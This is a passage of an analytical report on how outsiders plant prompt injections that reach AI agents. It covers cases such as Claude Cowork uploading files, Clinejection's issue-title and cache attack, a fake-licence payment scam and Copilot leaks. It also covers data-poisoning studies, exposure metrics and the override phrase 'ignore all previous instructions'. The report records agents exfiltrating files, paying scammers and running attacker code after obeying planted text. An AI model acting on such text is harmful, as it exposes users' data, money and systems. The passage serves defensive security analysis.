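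A more recent Copilot flaw required a single click from the employee. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis could then steal emails, meeting details and login codes. The attack used "parameter-to-prompt injection", in which text in a link's address becomes part of the assistant's prompt. The agent receives the outsider's words as if the employee had typed them, so labels that separate staff requests from outside documents would mark them as a staff request. Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* lists this flaw as fully mitigated too.

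Calendar invitations pose much the same problem as email. Some calendar programs add an invitation before the recipient accepts it, so a stranger's text can appear among the day's real meetings. EchoLeak's researchers had to guess what employees would ask about, but the sender of an invitation has less to guess, because "What's on my calendar today?" is an obvious question for an assistant.

### Claude Cowork: an uploaded file

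In January 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of Claude Cowork, an agent for everyday office work that can read folders on the user's computer. Two days later, PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* showed how a document could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker.

In the demonstration, the user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property appraisals and loan estimates, then uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. The document appeared to contain a "skill", a set of instructions for a particular kind of task, but it also held hidden instructions in white, 1-point text with almost no space between the lines. When the user asked it to analyse the folder with the new skill, Cowork followed the hidden instructions and uploaded the largest available file to an account the attacker controlled, without asking for the user's approval.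 The file included financial figures and partial social security numbers.

Willison (2026) points out in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* that Cowork allowed outgoing traffic only to listed domains, but that Anthropic's own domain was among them. The hidden instructions supplied the attacker's access key for Anthropic's file service, so the file went to an approved domain but into the attacker's account. A list of domains can't catch this, because the user's account and the attacker's are at the same address.

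PromptArmor ran this attack on Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In a separate test, a malicious guide for software developers got the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records by the same route. Both tests were demonstrations on files PromptArmor chose, with no real victim. PromptArmor gives no success rates, so the tests show that both models can fail but not how often.

Security researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product, and PromptArmor says Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) dates its discovery to October 2025, but names Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, as the affected product. Anthropic advised Cowork users to keep sensitive files away from the agent and watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor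 objected that Anthropic was also encouraging people to use Cowork to organise their desktops, and agreed with Willison that it isn't fair to expect ordinary users to recognise signs of prompt injection.

The Cowork user was honest and brought in someone else's file, but at the online shop an attacker could attach the file to a message themselves. An employee who opened it might see only a receipt, while the support agent would receive all the text its software extracted, whatever the colour or size. PromptArmor calls hidden text like this "effectively impossible to detect", which is fair for someone looking at the page, but a program could compare the extracted text with what is visible, or show the employee exactly what the agent will read.

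A file can also disrupt an agent without containing any instructions. PromptArmor gave Claude a text file with a name ending in ".pdf". After Claude tried to read it once, every later message in that conversation produced an error. PromptArmor suggests that attackers could use this to stop an agent from working, but didn't demonstrate such an attack. A customer who disables only their own chat does little damage, but the same file might do more if one agent handled a whole queue of tickets in a single conversation.

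### Do logins and identity checks help?

None of these three attacks required the attacker to prove who they were. The Salesforce form accepted an invented name, and the Cowork attacker only had to get a file to the user. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* describes the Copilot attack as "remote, unauthenticated". Copilot required a login from the employees who asked it questions, but not from the people who sent the emails it read.

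If the shop let only customers with an account and a past order use its chat, an attacker would have to buy something and would probably leave a card number and a delivery address. That should put off people who are only curious or who fear being caught. The shop could also count each customer's attempts, close an abusive account and give the police a name. It is uncertain how many attackers a login would deter, because none of the reports on these cases measures this.

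A login has another advantage, which concerns blast radius more than reach. Once the shop knows who is asking, its software can limit the agent to that customer's own orders, whatever the messages contain. This works well when the customer talks to the agent directly, but it would not have stopped ForcedLeak, because that agent was working for an employee who was entitled to see every lead.

Requiring customers to log in doesn't make their text any safer. The model reads the same words whether or not the shop knows who sent them, and a verified customer can still lie about a refund. The customer also may not have written the text. If an honest customer forwards a doctored PDF, the identity check gives no information about who doctored it.

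Stolen accounts create a worse problem. Dehghantanha warns that an attacker who takes over an email account can send malicious instructions through a channel that looks legitimate. The emails would pass checks on the sender's domain because they really come from that account. Emails from an attacker who had registered their own domain would also pass. If the shop's agent gave verified senders more freedom, a stolen account would be more useful to the attacker than an anonymous one.

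Some channels can't require a login without defeating their purpose. A sales form is for strangers, and a new supplier's first email comes from somebody the company doesn't know yet. Where a login is practical, it makes writing to the agent somewhat harder and riskier, which lowers the "how easily" part of adversarial reach, but it doesn't reduce how much a customer can write once logged in. The shop can reasonably expect fewer attacks after adding a login, but it shouldn't raise the agent's refund limit because of it.

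## What can anyone plant on the open web or in public code?

Anyone can publish almost any text on the open web, but most of it will never reach a particular agent. In other ways the web suits an attacker better than email does. An attacker can cheaply publish a page under a false name, and can then rewrite it as often as they like without anyone at the online shop noticing. One page can also affect every agent that opens it, whichever company runs the agent.

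The number of agents a page misleads is roughly N × r × f, where N is the number of agents that run a search the page is relevant to, r is the share of them that open the page, and f is the share of those that follow its instructions. If 100,000 agents run the search, 5% open the page and one in 500 of those follows the instructions, the page misleads ten agents. These figures are invented, but they show how an attack that nearly always fails can still be worthwhile on the web, because a page can reach many more targets than an email to a single shop.

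### Getting a page found

Search ranking largely determines r, so it is part of adversarial reach. A search tool gives the agent a short list of results, and the agent doesn't see pages that aren't on it. Marketers have long used search engine optimisation (SEO) to move pages up in search results, for example by adding the words people search for or by getting other sites to link to them. When criminals do the same for a harmful page, security researchers call it SEO poisoning.

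Outsiders have more reach when an agent searches for an obscure product name or error message than for a common one, because their pages have fewer competitors. A new page about kettles has to compete with every large retailer, but a page about one discontinued model may have only a handful of rivals. The shop's agent searches the web for obscure products like that one, because its own price list covers the ones that are easy to look up.

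An attacker can also avoid the ranking problem by writing somewhere that agents already look.

| Where the text goes | What an outsider needs | What gets an agent to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Their own web page | Cheap or free hosting | A good search ranking, or a link |
| A comment or review on another site | Often a free account | The agent opens that page before a moderator deletes the comment |
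| A job advert or marketplace listing | An account, sometimes a fee | The agent searches that site |
| A prepared link to an AI assistant | A page or email to put it in | A person clicks it |
| A bug report on a public code project | A free account | Nothing, if an agent handles new reports |
| A public code library | A free account | Someone considers using the library |

### How common are planted instructions?

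In April 2026, Google reported on a search for planted instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies 2 to 3 billion web pages a month. Its researchers looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", used the company's Gemini model to judge whether the text seemed out of place, and then checked the results themselves. Most pages containing such phrases were articles about prompt injection.

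Even a real instruction to AI agents may be well meant. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on planted text by telling AI agents not to follow the commands quoted in the report.

Many of the instructions Google found were pranks, such as invisible text telling assistants to change their tone. Some site owners wanted AI summaries to include useful context, and others wanted assistants to recommend their business. Several tried to keep AI agents away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of the instructions were meant to steal data or delete the user's files, but Google considered these crude and unlikely to work. Its example of data theft was a site owner's experiment. Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that security researchers had published in 2025.

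Google also found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but it gives no absolute numbers. The monthly archives also differ in size, and Google doesn't say whether it allowed for that. The rise suggests growing interest, as Google argues, but an operator can't use it to estimate how likely an agent is to meet a malicious page.

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive for nearly 4,000 phrases and confirmed 12,075 planted instructions on 9,676 pages. That is about eight pages per million, so an agent opening 1,000 random pages a day would reach one of these roughly every four months.

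An agent's exposure depends on which sites it visits. Planted instructions were rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, so an agent that answers common questions from well-known sources should encounter fewer of them. But shopping and job-listing sites had higher rates even among fairly popular sites, and a support agent checking prices is likely to visit shopping sites.

Site operators wrote 80.6% of the instructions to AI. People who post material such as job adverts and marketplace listings wrote 17.6%, and only 1.8% came from comments and similar contributions. Strangers don't yet seem to be filling other people's sites with such instructions, but text on a well-known site may still be unsafe because the site's owner may not have written all of it.

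Khodayari and colleagues then used two services that scan the internet for servers, which brought the total to 15,387 instructions. Only 13 of these were meant to steal data, but their main targets were customer-support agents like the shop's. The most common wording, which appeared 3,504 times, told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers. Thousands more were meant to stop AI companies from reusing personal information or copyrighted text, or to trick bots into revealing themselves. About half of all the instructions were in HTTP headers, technical details that a server sends with a page, so an agent that receives only the page's text would never see them.

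These counts are minimums. The search could miss instructions that used unfamiliar wording or another language, and the archive leaves out most pages that require a login. A site can also show AI agents one version of a page and everyone else a harmless one. A careful attacker would hide instructions in some of these ways, so the scans count pranks and protests more reliably than serious attacks.

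Forcepoint, a security company that sells protection against planted instructions, published ten examples in the same week as Google. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes a hidden comment with a PayPal link and directions for sending $5,000. Two other pages contain instructions for the agent, one to run a command that deletes files and the other to provide a secret API key (a password one program uses to access another).

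Sewani treats all ten as attacks, but some look more like jokes. One page tells the model to write a poem about corn, and another tells it to repeat the word "cows" in any summary. The page that asks for the API key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", which is what players look for in hacking puzzles.

Sewani also argues that similar wording on several sites suggests "organized tooling rather than isolated experimentation". Khodayari and colleagues found even more repetition, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the instructions. But "ignore all previous instructions" is a well-known phrase, and people copying it from each other would produce the same pattern. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* compared the Google and Forcepoint reports and concluded that neither team had found evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

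### A $3 licence for a fake library

By July 2026, at least one attacker had become more organised. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a group of websites that combined search ranking with hidden instructions to get money from agents. (Zscaler sells detection for this sort of attack.)

One of the sites posed as the documentation for "requests-secure-v2", a fake Python library. The attacker had filled the page's code with search terms about installing and troubleshooting the library. An agent searching for help with either might then find the site, especially since few honest pages would mention a fake library.

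The attacker hid text far off the left edge of the page, claiming that the agent's error came from a missing licence key and that a $3 developer licence would fix it. The attacker repeated this in the page's structured data, a block of labelled facts meant for search engines, where the $3 looked like an ordinary product price. The agent could pay by card or send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency. After a crypto payment, the site would generate a fake key.

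Like the false diagnoses in the server-log study, this text offers the agent help with its task. A developer has asked the agent to fix an error, and the page offers a cause and a cheap solution. Human developers could be fooled too, since the visible page also asked them to pay.

Zscaler traced the site to a GitHub account with ten code repositories, each linked to a similar website. SC Media reports that other sites asked for small payments to settle copyright disputes or download market analyses. The attacker's crypto wallet had received larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects the money came from earlier scams. Zscaler reports no payment that clearly came from an agent.

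Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools to see whether it would pay. It told the agent to operate independently, gave it no spending limit, and ran it in an isolated test environment with no real money. Four of the 26 models Zscaler tried made the payment: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.

Zscaler describes its findings as "measurable real-world impact", which is too strong for a sandbox test. Zscaler doesn't say how many times it ran each model, and a model that refused once might pay on another attempt, so "4 of 26" is a count of models rather than an attack success rate. It also doesn't report how often an agent would find the page through its own searches. The test does show that some models will pay if they read the page and can make payments, and a $3 charge could fit within many businesses' spending limits.

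A second site imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. It contained hidden text instructing models to treat the fake address as the authoritative one and rank it first for searches such as "Is DeBank safe?" Zscaler again tested 26 models, asking them to identify trustworthy DeBank sites. None accepted the fake when they also had the official site's content. Without that content, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared alongside other web pages, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only page provided.

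A high ranking gets the fake page read. This result shows that it can also help the attacker by pushing the genuine page off the list, which leaves the model with nothing to compare the fake page with.

### Recommendations planted by businesses

Legitimate companies also plant text for AI assistants, and some do so without relying on search results. Many assistants can be opened through a link that fills in a prompt. Microsoft (2026) found businesses using "Summarize with AI" buttons whose links contained an additional request, such as to remember the company "as a trusted source". If the assistant has long-term memory and obeys, the request could affect its advice weeks later.

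Microsoft calls this "AI Recommendation Poisoning". Its researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies. The companies were in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. Every case they found involved a real business rather than hackers or scammers. Some of the prompts put whole paragraphs of marketing copy into the assistant's memory.

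A company needs very little skill to do this. Microsoft found free software, advertised by its makers as an "SEO growth hack for LLMs", that adds the buttons to a website. When a visitor clicks one, the text arrives as part of the visitor's own prompt, as in the one-click Copilot attack.

Microsoft counted attempts, but it doesn't report how many assistants stored the requests or changed their recommendations as a result. It says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce previously reported behaviour. Its example of a finance chief who commits millions to a supplier because of a planted memory is hypothetical.

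A company that makes these requests only to get more recommendations could also make it easier for someone else to mislead its customers' assistants. Microsoft points out that many of these websites have comments or forums. An assistant that has learned to trust the whole site may also trust a stranger's comment there, contrary to the least-trusted-contributor rule.

### Cline: one bug report

On GitHub, anyone with a free account can open an "issue", a public bug report or request, on a public code project. In December 2025, the maintainers of Cline, an AI coding tool with about 5 million installs, added an agent to read and respond to new issues. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and could carry out any command on its machine. Its settings allowed any GitHub user to start it by opening an issue.

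In *Clinejection*, security researcher Adnan Khan explains how a stranger could use a single issue to take over Cline's releases. The software inserted the issue's title into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message, with an instruction to install a "helper" package before continuing. Packages can run a script during installation, so the attacker's code would run before the model could inspect it. Khan tested this on his own copy of the project, and the agent installed the package in every attempt.

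The agent didn't have the tokens (a kind of password) needed to publish new versions of Cline, which should have limited the blast radius. But it shared a cache with the job that published test versions every night, as Willison (2026) explains. A cache stores files so that automated jobs don't have to download them each time. An attacker could use it to reach the tokens in three steps:

1. The attacker's script fills the cache with more than 10 GB of junk, which makes GitHub delete the older files.
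2. The script adds altered files under the names that the nightly job looks for.
3. At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job loads the altered files, which send its publishing tokens to the attacker.

The tokens used to publish test versions could also publish the main versions, so the attacker could have sent malicious code to every user with automatic updates.

Anyone who could open an issue could influence the agent, and the agent could write to the cache, so under the least-trusted-contributor rule the cached files deserved no more trust than a stranger's upload.

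Khan reported the problem privately to Cline on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to contact the company. He published his findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent the same day. The company also tried to cancel its publishing tokens, but deleted the wrong one for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the npm token that was still active to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool.

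The new version installed OpenClaw, the agent framework, on users' computers without asking. It made no other changes and was available for roughly eight hours, according to SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised*. Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious (AI Incident Database, *Incident 1680*), but whoever held the token could have added something much worse.

It isn't certain that the token came from an attack on the issue agent, and SafeDep says nobody has publicly confirmed how it was stolen. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), attributes the release to a compromised publishing token. Khan found suspicious failures in the nightly job between 31 January and 3 February, which matched the traces left by a cache-attack tool he had written and published. He considers the issue agent the most obvious way in. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* goes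 further and concludes that the attacker found Khan's proof of concept before he announced it, then used the same flaw.

Even so, the case is stronger evidence of danger than most of the web scans, because Khan showed that the agent obeyed an issue title written by a stranger, and someone did misuse Cline's credentials. The attacker's task was also easier than on the wider web, because the agent read every new issue and the attacker didn't need a good search ranking.

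### Agents that check other people's code

As a precaution, a developer might ask an agent to check a stranger's library for security problems before using it. A thorough agent will read whatever files the library's author included, so if the author is an attacker, the check itself leads the agent to read the attacker's text.

On 8 July 2026, Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, published an attack called "Friendly Fire" that exploits such security checks. The institute's *Exploit Brief* describes how they spread instructions through a library's source code. When an agent reviewed the library, it ran the attacker's program on the user's computer, apparently as part of the check. The attack didn't depend on plug-ins or special configuration files, which a cautious user might have known to avoid.

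The attack worked on two widely used coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, running recent models that included Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The Hacker News (2026) reports that both were standard installations with an autonomous mode switched on, in which the agent approves its own commands. Vaughan (2026), in *The Friendly Fire Exploit*, argues that Codex's default settings would have blocked the attack.

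The AI Now Institute doubts that asking a person to approve each command is enough. Busy developers may trust the agent too readily, or tire of the requests and approve them without reading. This is compatible with Vaughan's point. The default settings can stop this attack, but their interruptions also give developers a reason to switch to the autonomous mode.

AI Now draws a much broader conclusion, that agentic AI isn't fit for cyber defence, national security or critical infrastructure. The attack alone doesn't establish this, because it shows only that particular products were unsafe in a particular mode, not how often such attacks succeed. The conclusion also depends on the argument, which David C shares, that language models can't reliably separate instructions from data, and on AI Now's judgement that operators won't be able to compensate with other controls.

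Its narrower advice is easier to support. AI Now recommends against using any agent that reads untrusted data if the agent can also run arbitrary code or access security-critical systems, including the computer it runs on. A developer could follow part of this advice by letting an agent read the library but not run anything. The attacker's program could not start then, but the library's author could still try to persuade the agent to report that the code is safe. For that reason, AI Now also warns against relying on such an agent's output for security decisions.

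## Can adversarial reach be measured?

An operator can estimate adversarial reach channel by channel, but no single number measures it well. The obvious measure is the share of an agent's input that outsiders wrote. If the support agent read 10,000 words while handling a refund and a stranger wrote 50 of them, the share would be 0.5%. This is easy to calculate from a record of past sessions, but it doesn't account for how much the words affect what the agent does. A single sentence in the stranger's 50 words might affect the agent's actions more than 5,000 words from an honest manufacturer's manual.

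### A few texts among millions

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) attacked systems that search a store of documents and add the best matches to the model's input, as Microsoft 365 Copilot does. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, for example that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, and plants a few texts in the store. In the harder version, the attacker couldn't read the store, query the model or find out which search method the system used.

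The search had to select each planted text, and the model had to give the false answer after reading it. A text that merely repeats the question is easy to find but doesn't produce the false answer, so the researchers wrote each text in two parts, one to match the question and one to supply the answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 clean ones, the models gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions.

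Five texts are about two of every million in that store. But the model reads only the few texts that the search returns, and the planted texts can take up most of those places. The attacker's share of the store therefore badly understates how much of the model's input the attacker controls when the model answers.

The models are now old. The attacker also has to write new texts for every question, so corrupting 1,000 answers at five texts each would take 5,000 texts. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes a later attack that needs only one text per question.

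PoisonedRAG concerns retrieval, where a planted text affects only the answers it is retrieved for and the operator can delete it. Outsiders can also plant text in training data, which changes the model itself. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), a study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, measured how many planted documents it takes to do this. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), and mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents containing a trigger phrase followed by gibberish into the training data.

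The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and behaved normally otherwise. Success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their share of the training text. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest, which had trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

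The figure of 250 applies to one simple behaviour, which the researchers chose because they could measure it without further training. A subtler behaviour might need more documents, and the largest commercial models are much bigger than 13 billion parameters. In a separate test, continued training on clean text gradually weakened a similar backdoor. The online shop didn't assemble the training data, so it can't count such documents and has to rely on the model's developer.

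### What does control cost?

A count of the documents an outsider can control is more useful alongside the cost of controlling them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets and calculated what an outsider would pay to control part of a training set. One of the ten was LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million image addresses with captions. Anyone who trains on it has to download the images from those addresses. Some of the domains had expired, so an attacker could buy them and serve different images. Controlling 0.01% of LAION-400M, or roughly 40,000 images, would have cost no more than $60 a year.

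To check whether that would be enough to matter, the researchers trained an image model on a copy of the dataset with 1,000 altered images, and it misclassified the targeted image 60% of the time. They also bought six domains from each dataset and recorded who requested the missing images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Their estimate is unusually complete because it covers the price, the effect and the number of victims who would have downloaded the planted material.

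An attacker doesn't always need to spend the $60. Many training sets use snapshots that Wikipedia takes of its site on a predictable schedule. Wikipedia's editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, but if someone edits an article just before it is copied, the snapshot keeps the edit even after the live page is corrected.

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already bought domains to poison two of the datasets and found none. Six of the ten datasets have since adopted the integrity checks the team recommended, so the $60 price is out of date. The method is still useful because a price reflects how easily an outsider can write something into the data, which a percentage does not.

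### The attack-surface metric

Software engineers had tried to measure exposure long before language models. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, define a system's attack surface as the ways an adversary can enter it and potentially cause damage. They divide these into methods (pieces of code that receive or send data), channels (connections such as network sockets) and data items (such as files). Each gets a damage potential-effort ratio, written "der", which is the damage it could do divided by the effort an attacker needs to use it. The metric is three sums:

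⟨ Σ der(m), Σ der(c), Σ der(d) ⟩

where m runs over the methods, c over the channels and d over the untrusted data items. Damage depends on things like the privileges a method runs with, and effort depends on the access rights an attacker would have to obtain first. Suppose a public refund form has damage 6 and effort 1, while an administrator's page has damage 10 and effort 10. The form contributes 6 to the total and the administrator's page only 1, even though the page could do more damage. Manadhata and Wing admit that the choice of numbers is subjective.

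They also point out that the sums can mislead. A system with 1,000 entry points of ratio 1 scores 1,000, and a system with one entry point of ratio 999 scores 999, but most people would think the first was more secure. Their answer is to compare only similar systems, such as two versions of the same program, where they don't expect such extremes.

The metric assumes that every entry point has an exploitable flaw. That was cautious for ordinary software, but it fits language models fairly well because any channel that carries text can carry an injection. The metric fits them less well in that its ratio combines damage with ease of access, and so mixes blast radius with reach. It also has no term for whether the system selects a given input. An agent may never open an attacker's web page, whereas a network service generally processes whatever someone sends it.

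Newer work adapts existing scoring methods to AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) rates attack paths into a medical assistant using CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. It gives each step the scores of published flaws that resemble it, so the accuracy of a path's score depends on how closely those flaws match the steps.

### Influence maps and levels of access

An operator can learn a lot without numbers by listing who can influence which inputs. Allahbakhsh and colleagues make this the third step of their method for testing AI systems and call the result an "adversarial influence map". The tester first decides which attackers to consider. A member of the public might send prompts or upload files, an insider might edit a knowledge base, and a supplier might alter a plug-in. The tester then traces how each attacker's material could reach the model, either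 directly, through prompts, or indirectly, through a source the model uses.

The worked example is an assistant that helps a company's security analysts decide which alerts are serious. The attacker has no account and can't see the assistant's instructions, but can choose the words in the log entries, email headers, file names, ticket comments and outside web pages that the assistant reads. Detection rules and the analysts' commands count as trusted. The map connects each outside source to a possible failure, such as the assistant playing down a serious alert so that no analyst looks at it.

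A map like this shows the support agent's operator where to look, but it doesn't rank the paths. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Risky-Bench*, offer a coarse ranking by how deep the attacker's access goes:

| Level of access | What the attacker can change | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interface | What users type and what the agent observes in its surroundings | A customer's message |
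| State | The agent's memory and the results its tools return | A false entry in the order system |
| Control | The agent's governing instructions | A rewritten refund policy in the system prompt |

Attacks in their tests generally succeeded more often at the deeper levels. The levels describe what an attacker can change but not how hard it is to gain that access, and an outsider can sometimes move from one level to a deeper one. The attacker in Xu and colleagues' memory experiments, for example, started with interface access and ended up changing the agent's state. An operator who rated that attacker by their initial access would have underestimated their reach.

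### How repeated tries add up

A simple model shows why the number of attempts matters. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose an agent reads a planted item with probability r and, having read it, obeys with probability s. (For a web page, s is the share f from the previous section's estimate.) One try succeeds with probability rs and fails with probability 1 − rs. If n tries are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − rs)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

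1 − (1 − rs)^n

If the agent reads one planted item in 20 and obeys one in 50 of those, rs is 0.001. The attacker's chance of at least one success is then 0.1% with one try, 9.5% with 100, 50% with about 700, and 63% with 1,000. An agent that resists 999 attempts out of 1,000 is therefore fairly safe from someone who can send it one letter, but not from someone who can send it a thousand emails.

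In the model, r and s also matter equally. Halving either one cuts the chance of at least one success in 1,000 tries from 63% to 39%. The next section covers measured values of s. Tests can also measure r, but few report it separately. *APEX-Harm* (2026), a safety test for agents in shared workspaces, records an "exposure rate", the share of runs in which the agent saw the planted instruction, whether or not the agent followed it. If the attack success rate and the exposure rate are both low, the attacks may have failed only because the agent didn't open the file.

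### Why real tries aren't independent

Attackers learn from failure, so the formula underestimates their chance of success. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven models on 1,024 browsing tasks, with up to 64 attempts per task. Against GPT-5.5, the original injections succeeded on 0.49% of tasks. At that rate per attempt, the formula predicts success on about 27% of tasks within 64 attempts. But the attacker revised the text after each failure and succeeded on 65%.

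The formula can also overestimate an attacker's success. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the original injections worked on 2.05% of tasks, which would imply 73% after 64 tries, but the attacker reached only 31%. This is probably because some tasks are much harder to attack than others. Extra attempts achieve little on tasks where an attack has almost no chance, and the average rate doesn't show this. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) found such a split in a small test. Attacks never succeeded in five of its 20 scenarios, wherever in the agent's work the planted text appeared. The odds of success also fell by a factor of about three for each turn's delay over the first three turns.

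Attackers also differ from one another. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which teams attacked an email system protected by several defences. Against one defence, a text classifier, the teams that succeeded had first made an average of 89 submissions, with a spread of 426. If every try had the same independent chance of success, the spread would be about as large as the average. A spread nearly five times larger suggests that some teams got in quickly while others needed hundreds or thousands of tries. If an operator plans for the average attacker, the plan may therefore not fit any actual attacker.

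Failures can also be correlated because the attempts are alike. In the extreme case, a text either always works on a model or never does, so sending it 1,000 times is no better than sending it once. Real models fall between this extreme and full independence. In a test on a very small model, *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated that ten different prompts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for one prompt sent ten times.

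This helps an operator who faces a single attacker who makes little effort, but it is bad for operators as a group. If 1,000 companies use the same model and someone finds a text that successfully attacks it, many of their systems could fail on the same day.

Detection reduces the attacker's chances by limiting n. If the operator notices each failed try with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good, the chance that the attacker ever succeeds is p / (p + d(1 − p)), where p = rs. With p at 0.001 and d at 1%, that chance is about 9%, however many times the attacker is willing to try. Without detection, it would approach 100% as the attacker kept trying.

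So even a weak detector can help a lot if the operator sees the failed attempts and the ban keeps the attacker out. Neither is certain, since attackers can open new accounts, practise on a private copy of the product or rewrite a web page unseen.

### Scoring the support agent's channels

The shop doesn't know r, s or n for its agent, but it can rank its channels. The table scores each channel from 0 (hard for an outsider) to 3 (easy), assuming the shop lets anyone write in without an account. The scores are judgements about an invented business.

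| Channel | Who can write | How cheaply | How likely the agent is to read it | How many tries | How long the text lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer message | 3: anyone | 3: free | 3: always | 2: many, but the shop sees them | 0: one conversation |
| Attachment | 3: anyone | 3: free | 3: nearly always | 2: many, but the shop sees them | 1: honest customers may forward it for weeks |
| Web page | 3: anyone | 2: free to publish, but ranking takes work | 1: only if a search finds it | 3: unlimited and unseen | 3: until its author removes it |
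| Price list | 0: a few staff | 0: needs a stolen account or an insider | 3: whenever a price comes up | 0: very few | 2: until staff notice |

The shop shouldn't add these scores up. The web page and the attachment would tie at 12, although the agent reads nearly every attachment and is unlikely to read any given web page. The price list would get 5, mostly because the agent relies on it, even though outsiders can barely influence it. Manadhata and Wing found the same weakness in their own sums.

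A better method is to take the lowest of the first three scores, because an attack must meet all three conditions. Someone must be able to write the text, at a price they will pay, in a place where the agent will read it. This gives messages and attachments a 3, the web page a 1 and the price list a 0. The last two columns show how much the attacker gains over time. A web page is unlikely to be read in any one search, but it may stay up for a year and be available to hundreds of searches.

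The scores depend on details that can change. If the shop's agent mostly searches for discontinued products, where an attacker's page has few rivals, the web page's chance of being read should be 2. If the shop gave the agent a memory shared between customers, a message could persist until somebody deleted the stored note, and the message's last score would rise from 0 to 3. An operator should score the channels again whenever the agent gets a new tool or a new place to store things.

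The columns leave out s, how readily the model obeys planted text, because it depends more on the model than on the channel. They also leave out damage. The shop can therefore change its model or its refund limit without redoing the table. By contrast, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) would treat any system that mixes untrusted content with instructions and private data as high risk unless it has strong controls. That is a sensible default, but it would not distinguish the shop's inbox from its web search.

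### Has anyone checked such scores against real incidents?

No published score of an agent's exposure to outsiders, including those above, appears to have been validated against real incidents. Some frameworks aren't meant to predict incidents. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, Huang, Halak and Kang (2026) rate the feasibility of various attacks on an AI system from 0 to 3, using evidence such as its configuration files and security scans. They write that the ratings are not probabilities and don't predict how often incidents will happen. They prove mathematically that the ratings are consistent, so that strengthening a control never raises an attack's feasibility rating, but this kind of proof can't show that systems with high scores suffer more attacks.

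The older attack-surface metric has somewhat better support. Manadhata and Wing compared their method with data from Microsoft's security bulletins and surveyed expert Linux users. Most of the security patches they examined, in programs such as Firefox, lowered the score, as they should if the metric is valid. Their evidence from actual attacks was anecdotal. Three well-known worms didn't affect some versions of Windows with reduced attack surfaces.

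An operator can check part of its own table. The shop could publish a harmless page containing a unique marker, then count how often the marker appears in its agent's context window. This would give a measured value for r on the web channel, much as AIOpsShield's markers show which log fields outsiders can fill. Checking the whole score would require incident reports from many operators, broken down by channel, and the number of agents that used each channel without a harmful incident. Public reports of cases like ForcedLeak and Cline describe single failures, so they can't show whether a channel that scores 3 is successfully attacked more often than one that scores 1.

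## How often does planted text change what a model does?

Published attack success rates range from almost zero to above 90%, depending on the model, the attacker's effort and what the testers counted. In several tests, a single ready-made attack succeeds against the best models of 2026 well under 1% of the time. An attacker who can revise the text and try again often does far better.

### How an injection test works

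Testers give an agent a normal task, plant an instruction in something it will read, and check whether the agent carries it out. Many use AgentDojo, an open-source framework from ETH Zurich that simulates an office, a travel service, a Slack workspace and a bank. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed.

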